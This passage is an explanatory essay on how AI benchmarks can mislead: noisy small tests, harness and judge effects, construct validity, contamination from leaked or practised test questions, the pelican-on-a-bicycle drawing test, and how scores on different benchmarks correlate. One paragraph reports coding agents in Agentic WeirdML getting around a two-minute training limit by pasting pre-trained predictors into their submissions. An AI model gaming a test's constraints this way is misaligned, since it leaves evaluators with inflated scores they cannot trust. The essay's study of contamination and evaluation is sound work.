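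Ihle and Bynke illustrate the point with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) to put the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. By their estimate, a score of 50% on the private part of FrontierMath's hardest tier would place a model at 161.6 ± 0.75 on the index, and a score of 95% would place it at 176 ± 4. The uncertainty grows about fivefold, compared with a little over twofold under the formula above. They assume that scores are equally noisy at every level, and acknowledge that this assumption is poor near the top and bottom.

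An author with 1,000 questions therefore has to choose how widely to spread their difficulty. If the questions are all about equally difficult, the test can detect small differences between models near that level and almost nothing elsewhere. If they range from easy to hard, the test covers more models, but its results are noisier because there are fewer questions at each level. This tradeoff is much more severe with 50 questions. A hobbyist who wants to know when models first manage a particular task should probably keep the questions close together in difficulty and accept that the test will saturate soon afterwards. Following gradual progress for years requires a wide spread, and probably more questions than one person can write.

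A saturated test still shows that models can do the task. For this reason, Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, thinks even a benchmark saturated on the day of its release can be valuable. He suggests publishing a few of the harder items first, as a trial, before spending months on the rest.

### The harness and the settings

Bjarnason and colleagues also ran their models on the same 500 tasks in two harnesses, a minimal one of their own and a more elaborate one called R2E-Gym. Devstral 2 scored 63.5% in the minimal harness and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. A second model, which its makers had trained with R2E-Gym, scored 31.4% in the minimal harness and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. Someone who used only R2E-Gym would have thought the two models equally good, and adding more questions would not have corrected this, even though Devstral 2 solved twice as many tasks in the minimal harness.

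Settings can distort scores in a similar way. The second model's score in the minimal harness fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when the researchers set the temperature to zero, which many testers do hoping for repeatable results. Anthropic also found a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. Sometimes part of a test won't run. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* mentions that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified.

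Seemingly neutral limits can favour one style of work. Vending-Bench ends a run after 2,000 messages, however many simulated days have passed, so a model that spends more messages checking its work gets fewer days to sell drinks. The model also sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history and any notes it has saved, so a poor result could be due to bad business sense or bad note-taking.

For these reasons a low score is weaker evidence than a high one, and testers should try to help a model succeed before claiming that it lacks an ability. But if they help each model differently, the scores are no longer comparable. Epoch AI therefore runs two kinds of test. It uses one standard harness to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do.

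### Marking

Wrong answer keys limit how high an accurate model can score, and the audits of Humanity's Last Exam found many of them. If 5 of 50 keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. Open-ended work, such as an essay or a piece of software, has no answer key, so the benchmark's author often uses an LLM judge.

In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, Luu examined one such test, Senior SWE-Bench from Snorkel AI. It counts a solution as "tasteful" only if it passes several criteria, some of which a language model marks. Luu had a coding agent repeat the marking ten times on the same solutions from two models, and the verdict differed from the published one 23% of the time. When a different model did the marking, fewer than half as many solutions passed. Yet on the leaderboard people were sharing, the models were only 0.6 percentage points apart,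 at 25.0% and 24.4%.

The test also fails any solution at least twice as long as the reference solution. One model passed a task with 121 lines against a reference of 61, and one more line would have failed it. On another task, a model failed because it spread over several lines what looked to Luu like the same fix as the reference. Reducing a continuous measure to pass or fail discards information, and each model had only one attempt per task here.

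A judge's errors don't simply cancel out. If it wrongly passes a share f of bad answers and wrongly fails a share g of good ones, a model whose true score is p will get

measured score = p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f

and the gap between any two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − f − g. With both error rates at 20%, models that deserve 60% and 40% get 56% and 44%. It is worse if the judge is kinder to one model than another, because that can reverse the ranking.

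To check a judge, the author can ask two people to mark a random sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the model. The author should count false passes and false fails separately, because overall agreement can mislead. If 90% of the answers are bad, a judge that fails everything agrees with the people 90% of the time. It also helps to check how often the two people agree with each other, since a judge can't match both of them when they differ. A sample of 100 answers gives only a rough estimate, since ten errors would fit a true error rate from about 6% to 17%.

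If a check shows that the judge marks answers badly, the author needs to mark all of them again. Willison's smevals, a tool for small test suites, separates running the models from marking their answers, so an author can replace a bad judge without running the models again.

### Whether the name fits

A test can have plenty of questions, a fair harness and accurate marking and still measure something other than what its name suggests. Psychologists call the match between a test and what it is supposed to measure construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of published language-model benchmarks. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly up to 2024, to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. A team of 29 experts then reviewed those papers.

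Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions covered contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence that their test was valid. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These judgements are somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

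Home-made tests weren't in the sample, and they are probably worse on statistics. They may well be better on definitions, because a narrow test can be named for exactly what it asks. It is clear what it means to say whether a coordinate is land or water, but less clear that the result measures "spatial reasoning" or "world knowledge". Similarly, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a well-known set of school maths problems, a generally valid test of school maths but a less certain one of logical reasoning. Burnham claims only that models that do well on the science questions in GPQA Diamond will do well on other questions of that kind.

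The choice of items can also make a test narrower than it looks. Competition problems written for people without calculators use convenient numbers, so they don't show how well a model handles awkward ones. *The Flaw of Averages* found that biology questions dominate ARC-Easy, a test of general school science, so a model that is good at biology but weak at physics can seem good at science in general.

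Luu's other example, a coding benchmark called DeepSWE from the company Datacurve, shows why precision isn't enough. On its 113 tasks, GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.8 on 57 and worse on 22, with 34 ties. Chance would very rarely produce such a lopsided result. But Luu mostly uses coding agents for serious work in the language Rust. Only four of the tasks that separated the models were in Rust, and only one of those vaguely resembled anything Luu had done in the past year. Luu therefore still had no idea which model to use, even though GPT-5.5 was clearly better at DeepSWE's tasks.

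*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two statistical conditions for checking whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named after. Scores on several tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should do so more closely than scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). For example, scores on a new test of mathematical reasoning should correlate more strongly with scores on other maths tests than with scores on French tests. A hobbyist who has run only six models can't say much about either condition, because correlations among six points are very unreliable.

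### A checklist for readers

- How many separate questions are there, if near-copies count as one? With 50, ignore gaps of less than about 14 points, or 20 if the author didn't compare the models question by question.
- Did each model get several attempts, and does the score cover all of them or only the best?
- Are most models between about 20% and 80%? If they all crowd near the top or bottom, the ranking means little.
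- If a model failed, did anyone try another prompt, a better harness or a larger budget?
- Who or what marked the answers? If it was a language model, look for a comparison with human markers.
- Are the questions and the models' full answers public? Read a few that the best model got "wrong" before believing the score.
- Does the headline claim still hold if a plain description of the tasks replaces the benchmark's name?

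## Leaked test questions and models trained for the test

A benchmark score is useful if it indicates how well a model would do on similar tasks it hasn't seen. It stops indicating this when the model has already seen the questions, or when its developer has trained it to do well on them. Error bars don't show this problem, because a model that has memorised the answers scores high every time.

### Four ways a score can lose its meaning

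The simplest problem is that a benchmark posted online may end up word for word in a model's training data, because developers train models on text from all over the web. This can happen even to careful teams. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, all of which is public, and found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had been reporting ZebraLogic scores for the model and has since fixed the error.

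Near copies are much more common. Spiesberger and colleagues also looked for training examples that pose the same task as a test question in different words, or that give away the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming-contest site CodeForces. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and many programmers have written such a function without ever hearing of the benchmark. Discussion of a test can also leak into training data. For example, a model running the simulated business in Vending-Bench recalled the paper that describes the benchmark.

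A developer might also train on a test deliberately, by collecting good answers to it or writing thousands of examples in its style. Most people would call this cheating, and it is hard for outsiders to prove.

Finally, a developer can train a model on the kind of task a test uses, for example by giving it lots of practice at multiple-choice exams. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt don't consider this malpractice, but their paper *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025) shows that it can change scores a great deal. They compared 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, the school maths test. For the same amount of training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on multiple-choice questions or maths problems, and the newer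 models' lead shrank to about half a point, which was not statistically significant.

This pattern probably arose because the newer models had become better at multiple-choice tests in general. Leaked answers would not explain it well, because on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no significant lead until the researchers put the same questions into MMLU's multiple-choice format.

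Training a model on the type of question in a test can make its score misleading, depending on what people take the score to mean. A model that has practised school maths really is better at school maths, but its score is misleading if it is supposed to show that the model reasons well in general.

(Agents can also find answers during the test, in leftover files or on the web. Angulo and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of contamination, because it depends on the particular run and no amount of cleaning the training data prevents it.)

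### What each check can detect

A canary string is a unique run of characters that benchmark creators put in their files so that developers can find and discard any document containing it. BIG-bench introduced the idea in 2022. If a model can recite the string, at least one document containing it was in the training data. According to the LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings*, models including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can recite BIG-bench's string.

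This is weak evidence that those models saw the questions, because people also put the string in blog posts about AI evaluation. A model that can't recite the string may still have seen the questions, since people can easily leave it out when they copy a question into a forum. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, has the same string in its public files and in every item of an unpublished set. If a model recites the string and its developer never had access to the public files, the private set must have leaked, but it would be hard to establish that a developer never had access to a public web page.

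Developers also search their training data for passages that share long runs of words with a benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues tested the methods that Anthropic, OpenAI and the Olmo team have described on the near copies they had found. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the methods removed 10.9% of the near copies for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

Outsiders usually can't search the training data, but they can write a new test that closely matches the original and see whether models do worse on it. The best-known example is GSM1k, a counterpart to GSM8K that Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI introduced in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Human annotators wrote its 1,205 problems without help from a language model, and the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those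 in GSM8K.

They then checked that the new problems were as hard as GSM8K's. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

Some newer models did up to 8% worse on the twin test than on the original, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at nearly every size. The models with the largest drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the original questions, which suggests they had partly memorised them. But the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models, showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved over half of the new problems.

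Later work makes the leading models' good result less reassuring. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. A twin test would have shown no gap, because the training helped with any question of the same kind. In a more realistic experiment, where near copies made up 4 in every 10,000 training examples, scores on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points.

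The gains mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks, though the comparison test for MuSR was so hard that the model scored close to chance on it. With exact copies of MBPP problems, accuracy rose by 17 points on the copied half and 9 on the other, so a twin test would have revealed about half of the inflation. GSM1k therefore shows that leading models hadn't simply memorised GSM8K's answers, but heavy practice at school maths may still have raised their scores. The 19-point advantage that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found suggests that practice mattered a lot.

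An easier check, which one person can do, is to alter the original questions by changing names or numbers, or by adding a clause that doesn't affect the answer. *Welcome to Kubi's Benchmark*, for example, describes a hobbyist's test that includes altered versions of well-known questions. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the alterations before scoring any models and reporting the scores on both versions. Otherwise, a tester who suspects cheating can keep trying alterations until one makes the model look bad.

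While test questions stay private, exact copies of them can't enter a model's training data, but Angulo and colleagues point out that privacy does little to prevent other overlap. When a private medical test is built from published case reports, those reports are probably already in the training data. A new word problem may also follow a familiar template.

| Check | Exact copies | Near copies | Training on the test | Training on the category |
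|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Sometimes | Only if the string came with them | Unlikely | No |
| Twin test | Yes, if they raised the score | Partly | Yes, if the gains are narrow | No |
| Altered questions | Yes, if they raised the score | Partly | Yes, if the gains are narrow | No |
| Private questions | Prevents them | No | Makes it harder | No |

None of these checks detects training on the whole category. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjust for it by giving every model further training, which is rarely practical for a hobbyist and often impossible with a closed model. A clean result also applies only to the models tested. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, detection methods find past contamination but can't certify that a test will stay clean, so the test's author has to check again when new models come out.

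### The pelican on a bicycle

The best-known one-person benchmark is the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is an image file that describes shapes and their positions in text, so a language model can write one without an image generator. In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, Willison (2024) tried the prompt on 16 models in October 2024. Willison likes pelicans and was fairly sure that nobody had posted an SVG of a pelican on a bicycle online, where it might have entered the training data.

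The test has since become well known. By November 2026, Willison had tagged 161 blog posts with it. OpenAI showed a pelican on a bicycle in a video introducing GPT-6 Astra to developers, and Google's chief executive shared a game in which a pelican cycles around the company's campus. When a new model comes out, the drawings Willison posts are often among the most popular comments on the forum Hacker News. A developer could therefore get good publicity by training a model to draw one picture. The whole test is public, and it has no other questions that might reveal such training.

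Willison's main answer is that a developer who trained for the test would get caught. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (Willison, 2025), he says that if a model draws a suspiciously excellent pelican, he will ask it for other creatures on other vehicles. If those are much worse, the training will be obvious. He adds that the best pelicans at the time still looked awful, so any secret training was clearly not working well, and that an OpenAI employee had denied optimising for SVG art. The point about quality no longer holds, because Willison now calls many of the drawings excellent.

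In April 2026, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B small enough to run on a laptop drew a better pelican on a bicycle than Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.7, which got the bicycle frame wrong. The result made Willison (2026) slightly suspicious, so he used up a secret backup test, a flamingo on a unicycle. Qwen won that too, and Willison concluded that Alibaba probably wasn't cheating.

A Hacker News commenter, Topfi, later asked the same two models for an SVG of a sloth riding a skateboard. Qwen's sloth was barely recognisable and Opus's was far better. Topfi concluded that SVG tests had become polluted, intentionally or not.

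Both of them may be right about their own drawings. A flamingo on a unicycle is quite similar to a pelican on a bicycle, and a sloth on a skateboard is less so, so training on the pelican could have helped Qwen draw the flamingo but not the sloth. Or Qwen may be bad at drawing sloths. One or two drawings are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### Castillo's 1,008 drawings

In July 2026, Castillo ran a much larger version of this check, combining eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 prompts. Seven models from different developers drew each combination three times, producing 1,008 images. An eighth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action from 1 to 5, and each image's score was the average of the three ratings.

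If developers had trained on the test, pelicans on bicycles should have stood out. They came 42nd of the 48 combinations. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, and bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, just ahead of planes. (Some models had taken "plane" to mean a flat surface, and stood the animal on it.)

These rankings don't settle the matter, because a pelican on a bicycle may simply be hard to draw. A bicycle needs two matching wheels, a frame that reaches both of them, handlebars, a seat and pedals, and the judge found one of these parts missing or disconnected in two-thirds of the bicycle images. Castillo therefore fitted a regression that adjusts for difficulty. In words, it treats each score as

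score = the developer's general level + the difficulty of the combination + the developer's boost on pelicans + its boost on bicycles + its extra boost on pelicans riding bicycles + noise

If a developer had trained on the prompt, at least one of its three boosts should be clearly positive. With seven developers, there are 21 boosts to test.

None of the seven models had a significant boost on the exact pairing. The largest was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2 (p = 0.12, meaning that chance alone would produce a boost at least that far from zero about 12% of the time). The boosts on pelicans ranged from −0.11 to +0.14 points, and none was close to significant. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a boost of 0.27 points on bicycles (p = 0.022). But 21 tests at the usual 5% threshold should produce about one false positive by chance, and this result isn't significant after correcting for the number of tests.

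Castillo also checked whether the drawings looked memorised. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, and no other combination was unanimous. This is less suspicious given that 81% of the animals on bicycles and 78% of the pelicans in the rest of the grid also faced right, and two other combinations reached 20 out of 21. Other combinations had recurring props too, such as the sun drawn with every flamingo on a boat.

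The study makes blatant cheating by these seven developers unlikely, but it could have missed several kinds of training. The intervals averaged about ±0.6 points on the 5-point scale, so a developer could have gained half a point on the famous prompt without being noticed. Most of the uncertainty about the exact pairing of a pelican and a bicycle comes from having only three drawings of it per model. If all the drawings are equally noisy, 27 more from each model would narrow an interval of ±0.6 to about ±0.35, for around $15 at the study's average cost.

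More drawings wouldn't reveal training on pelicans if every developer had done it. The regression measures each developer's boost relative to the average of the seven, so a gain they all shared would make the combination look easy. The combination's low rank is some evidence against shared training, though a hard combination could have ranked even lower without it.

Another problem is that Castillo's design and Willison's spot checks work only if training on pelicans improves a model's pelican drawings more than its heron drawings. In the MuSR experiment, training on some questions improved results just as much on other questions of the same kind. The same may not be true of drawings, but if training on pelicans also improved a model's herons, the developer would be hard to catch.

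In the extreme case, a developer would train on a whole category, such as all SVG drawings or all animals on vehicles. Its results would improve across the whole grid, so they could not be distinguished from those of a generally better model. Castillo thinks this is more likely than training on the pelican alone. Google does it openly, and in October 2026 Willison described Google as the only developer whose staff were known to have invested in SVG specifically.

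The judge is another weakness, since Castillo didn't check how consistent its ratings were or how well they matched people's. It also comes from the same family as one of the models it rated. This matters less than it might because a bias toward one developer's style would raise that developer's scores for every animal and vehicle, and the regression removes differences that apply across all of them.

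Willison (2026) called the study excellent and far more diligent than the earlier spot checks. But it doesn't resolve the argument about the sloth, because the Qwen model Castillo tested was Qwen3.7-Max, not the small one on Willison's laptop.

### Whether obscurity protects a small test

Unlike the pelican test, most small tests are obscure. Their obscurity removes most of the motive for deliberately training models for them, but it does little to prevent accidental leaks, because a web crawler can collect an obscure page as easily as a famous one.

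Obscure tests are at a disadvantage in one respect, because developers remove the benchmarks they know about from their training data, and few of them will have heard of a hobbyist's test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes an unusually thorough check, in which researchers compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 questions, looking for exact matches, near copies and similar meaning. The questions came from 12 groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K, several versions of Terminal-Bench and two years of a mathematics competition, so the check would have missed a copy of a little-known test.

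Some small benchmarks include BIG-bench's canary string so that developers who filter for it will also remove the lesser-known test. This works only if developers filter for the string. Dave Orr of Google has confirmed that the company doesn't, and that it uses other methods to remove text containing benchmark questions. *reasons to care about canary strings* argues that those methods are weaker, while a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini thinks they are stronger. Both could be right. Searching for the questions themselves catches copies without a canary, but the developer presumably needs to have the questions first, and it probably doesn't have them for an obscure benchmark.

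Whether a test has near copies online depends little on how well known it is. An unknown test that asks for a function to flatten a list has near copies all over the web, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues found none for the better-known MuSR in the parts of Olmo 3's data that they searched. Unusual content therefore protects a test better than obscurity does. The wastewater engineer's questions on Kaggle draw on experience that isn't written up elsewhere online, so they should be fairly safe from near copies, at least for models trained before the questions appeared.

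Obscurity also tends to end when a test becomes interesting. If a hobbyist's test reveals a surprising ability, people will share it, quote its questions and post answers, and developers may start to notice. The first results are therefore usually the most trustworthy. An author can help later readers by recording when the test went online, so that they can compare that date with the date at which a model's training data ends. (Developers report those dates themselves, and outsiders can't verify them.)

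### Private tests and what privacy costs

The obvious alternative is never to publish the questions. Kagi, which sells a search engine and AI assistants built on other companies' models, has used private benchmarks for years to decide which models to use. Kagi (2024) describes the tests as mostly new and frequently changing, in the hope that models haven't seen them in training. One sample question asks for the capital of Finland, but tells the model to answer "Oslo" if the city's name begins with H.

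The drawback is that outsiders can't check the questions or the marking, which matters because answer keys may be wrong. In August 2025, Kagi's research assistant scored 95.5% on SimpleQA, a public set of short factual questions. Kagi believed this was the highest score at the time. Its staff went through the remaining errors and found some of the answer keys doubtful. For example, the key gives one painting in the series *The Slav Epic* as number 9, but the gallery that houses the series lists it as number 10. Kagi stopped trying to raise its score because it thought fitting its assistant to the test's quirks would make the product worse.

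Kagi could find these errors because SimpleQA is public. The questions in Kagi's own tests may be excellent, but they are private, so nobody outside the company can check them for similar errors. Readers can only infer things like the test's size from the published results. In November 2024, GPT-4o scored 48.39% on Kagi's test. If the test had fewer than 100 equally weighted questions, it must have had 31, 62 or 93, since no other number gives that percentage. The model used only 10,371 tokens in total, which also suggests a small test. With 62 questions, the margin of error would be about ±12 points.

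Private test questions aren't completely private, because an author who tests a closed model has to send them to the company that runs it. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) recommends treating a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model over the internet. It proposes a steady supply of new tasks, with many teams attempting each one over the same period. Its authors work at Kaggle, which runs such competitions, so they have a stake in that solution.

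A strict version of this rule would make it difficult to follow progress over time. If next year's model gets new questions, it may score higher only because the questions are easier. Zhang and colleagues needed paid annotators, several rounds of checking and hundreds of discarded problems to match the difficulty of one school maths test. Few hobbyists could do that every year. Sculley and colleagues accept a similar loss, and would give up exact reproducibility to get results that leaks haven't distorted.

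Authors can reduce the drawbacks of keeping questions private in less drastic ways. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95%. They thought companies typically don't train on questions sent in for testing, but held back some extra problems in case this was wrong. Angulo and colleagues suggest publishing the procedure for generating questions, so that anyone can produce a new set. This would work better for a test like the land-or-water map, where new coordinates are easy to generate, than for one that depends on an expert's judgement.

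For a one-person test, a reasonable compromise is to publish a random half of the questions and keep the rest private. A model that does much better on the public half was probably trained on it. After a few rounds of models, the author can publish the private half with the models' answers and write a replacement. Outsiders would have to wait until then to check the marking on that half. Topfi, who keeps even simple test questions private, reports major gaps between models' public scores and their performance on those tests. Without the questions, nobody else can tell whether the public scores or the private tests are at fault.

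## How well scores on narrow tasks predict general capability

A score on a narrow test is evidence about a model's wider abilities only if models that do well on that test also tend to do well on others. A stronger correlation makes the score better evidence of general capability, but it also means the test adds less to the broad benchmark scores developers already publish. If the correlation were perfect, the test would be redundant, because anyone could predict its result from those scores.

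### Whether models come in the same order

The simplest way to measure the match is a rank correlation. It takes the models that have scores on both benchmarks, ranks them on each, and compares the two rankings. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, n is the number of models, and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A rank correlation of 1 means that the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other, and 0 means that knowing one order doesn't help you guess the other. Ranks work better than raw scores because scores bunch up near 0% and 100%, so a plot of one benchmark against another is rarely a straight line.

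If five models finish in the same order on two benchmarks, except that the winner of the first comes third on the second, their rank differences are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 6, so Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. With so few models, a single model dropping two places lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.7.

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations for a set of benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common. Across 17 benchmarks, the median was 0.73. After sorting the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, it found a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. (The description of the method counts 15 benchmarks and swaps the last two figures, but Epoch AI's newsletter has them this way round.)

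If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.73 means that two models picked at random rank in the same order on both benchmarks about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is about 80% for benchmarks in the same category and about 75% for benchmarks in different categories. So a maths benchmark predicts the order of models on a coding benchmark almost as well as another coding benchmark does, though both get many pairs wrong.

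The median is less noisy than any of the individual correlations it summarizes. If two benchmarks had only five models in common, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.73 would run from about −0.4 to 0.98.

### One component with half the variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses all the benchmarks at once. Its input is a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. PCA finds a weight for each benchmark so that the weighted sum of a model's scores varies as much as possible from model to model. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the variation.) That weighted sum is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first. With two benchmarks, each model is a point on a graph. If the points form a long, thin cloud,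 the first component is a model's position along the cloud and the second is its position across it.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written by Greg Burnham after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, applies principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component explains about half the variance. All the benchmark weights Burnham lists for it are positive, so a model that scores high on this component tends to do well on all of those benchmarks.

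| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.30 |
| SimpleBench | Trick questions that people find fairly easy | 0.27 |
| Balrog | Playing games | 0.27 |
| WeirdML | Machine learning on odd data | 0.26 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Hard mathematics | 0.25 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 0.23 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 0.19 |

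SimpleBench, Balrog and WeirdML are unusual tests with little commercial importance, and WeirdML was written by one person. Yet they have nearly as much weight as GPQA Diamond, and more than SWE-bench Verified, on which developers have tried hard to raise their models' scores. Most models of that time scored close to zero on FrontierMath's hardest tier, so it did little to separate them. This may explain the tier's low weight, which needn't mean that research mathematics is a separate ability.

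Half the variance may sound unimpressive next to the 75% or 90% in other studies, but the share depends on how many benchmarks there are. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

At r = 0.5, that comes to 60% for five benchmarks and 51% for forty, so Burnham's figure implies an average correlation of about 0.5, assuming the benchmarks were on a common scale. This is well below Epoch AI's median of 0.73, perhaps because the larger set has more tests of video, games and computer use.

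### Earlier studies

Psychologists have known of a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the rest. They usually study it with factor analysis, a method related to PCA that models only the variation that tests share.

According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply factor analysis to language models. They analysed the results of 29 models on a suite of tests called HELM. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and they concluded that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) described the models better than one. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73, with a general factor accounting for 65.6% of the variance.

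*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores across 156 models and ten popular benchmarks. It argues for writing more unusual tests, because the ten benchmarks mostly measured the same thing.

The studies disagree about whether there are other factors beneath the general one. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) points out that the number of extra factors depends as much on the statistician's rule for how many to keep as on the data. It also reports a correlation of about 0.6 between Ilić and Gignac's general factor and a model's parameter count, so some of what these studies call general ability may be little more than model size.

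In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), Ye, Fu, Ren and Jia trained a small neural network on records from BIG-bench, a crowd-written collection of tasks. The network predicted a score from the task, the model's family and size, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. Its predictions explained over 95% of the variance in randomly held-out records. This test was relatively easy because the network had usually seen the same task attempted by a slightly larger or smaller model from the same family. The researchers also searched for a small set of tasks that could represent the whole collection, and found that variety among the tasks mattered. One set was as informative about new model families as BIG-bench Hard, a popular selection of difficult tasks, but only a third the size.

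### WeirdML, a one-person test that follows the rest

Håvard Ihle's *WeirdML* has a respectable weight in Burnham's analysis, and its design is public. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, supports its running costs. A model is given a description of a machine-learning problem and example code for loading the data, and writes a program that trains a small predictor from scratch. The test software runs the program for up to two minutes on one modest graphics card, checks its predictions against hidden labels, and returns the accuracy and any error messages. The model can submit five times, and its best submission counts. Most models go through this process five times for each of 17 tasks, and the final score is the average.

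In one task, each example has 512 points on a plane. Some trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are scattered at random. The program has to name the shape. In another task, it has to put nine shuffled pieces of a photograph back in place. Ihle has described the six original tasks in detail but given only the names of the newer ones, which should make the newer tasks harder to train for.

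Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on the six-task first version, *WeirdML Benchmark*, averaging 51%. No model did significantly better than chance on the hard version of the photograph task. Ihle noticed that they had all missed the main trick, which was to create many more training examples. The training data includes the correct position of every piece, so a program can rebuild the original photographs and cut them up again in new ways.

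WeirdML scores have risen a great deal since. GPT-5.5 reached 84.9% on the 17 tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 76.4%. *Agentic WeirdML* then ran both models as coding agents that could explore the training data and test ideas before submitting. GPT-5.5 rose to 88.3% and Opus 4.7 to 87.9%, narrowing GPT-5.5's lead from 8.5 points to 0.4. The best score by any model on each task averages 92.3%, which leaves WeirdML little room to separate stronger models.

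The agents also found a way around the two-minute limit. On four or five of the tasks, they trained a predictor in their own workspace and pasted it into the submission as a long string of text, so the submission didn't have to train anything. Ihle let the results stand because the rules didn't forbid this and it had made little clear difference to the scores.

WeirdML's trend over time also resembles that of METR's much more expensive project. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. In *WeirdML time horizons*, Ihle made the same calculation for WeirdML. The horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling roughly every five months. METR's doubling time was about seven months over the long run and about four after spring 2024.

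No one has timed people on the WeirdML tasks, though. Ihle asked four language models to estimate how long a typical AI researcher would need, and their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Ihle's own estimates for three of the tasks were a third to an eighth of theirs. Adjusting for this changes the horizons a lot but the doubling time only a little, to 5.7 months. So one person's test of odd problems showed about the same growth rate as METR's. But both tests rely heavily on programming, and they would probably have agreed less if one had tested, say, negotiation.

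### Models released years apart

Two benchmarks with nothing in common will still correlate if scores on both go up every year. Epoch AI warns about this in its own figures. METR's results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

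Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to measure the effect with 19 models that had scores on the same five benchmarks. Release date explained 47% of the variance on GSM8K, the school maths test, and 72% on GPQA Diamond. If scores on these two benchmarks were correlated only because both rose over time, the correlation would be √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58. That is not far below the 0.68 that Epoch AI found between categories.

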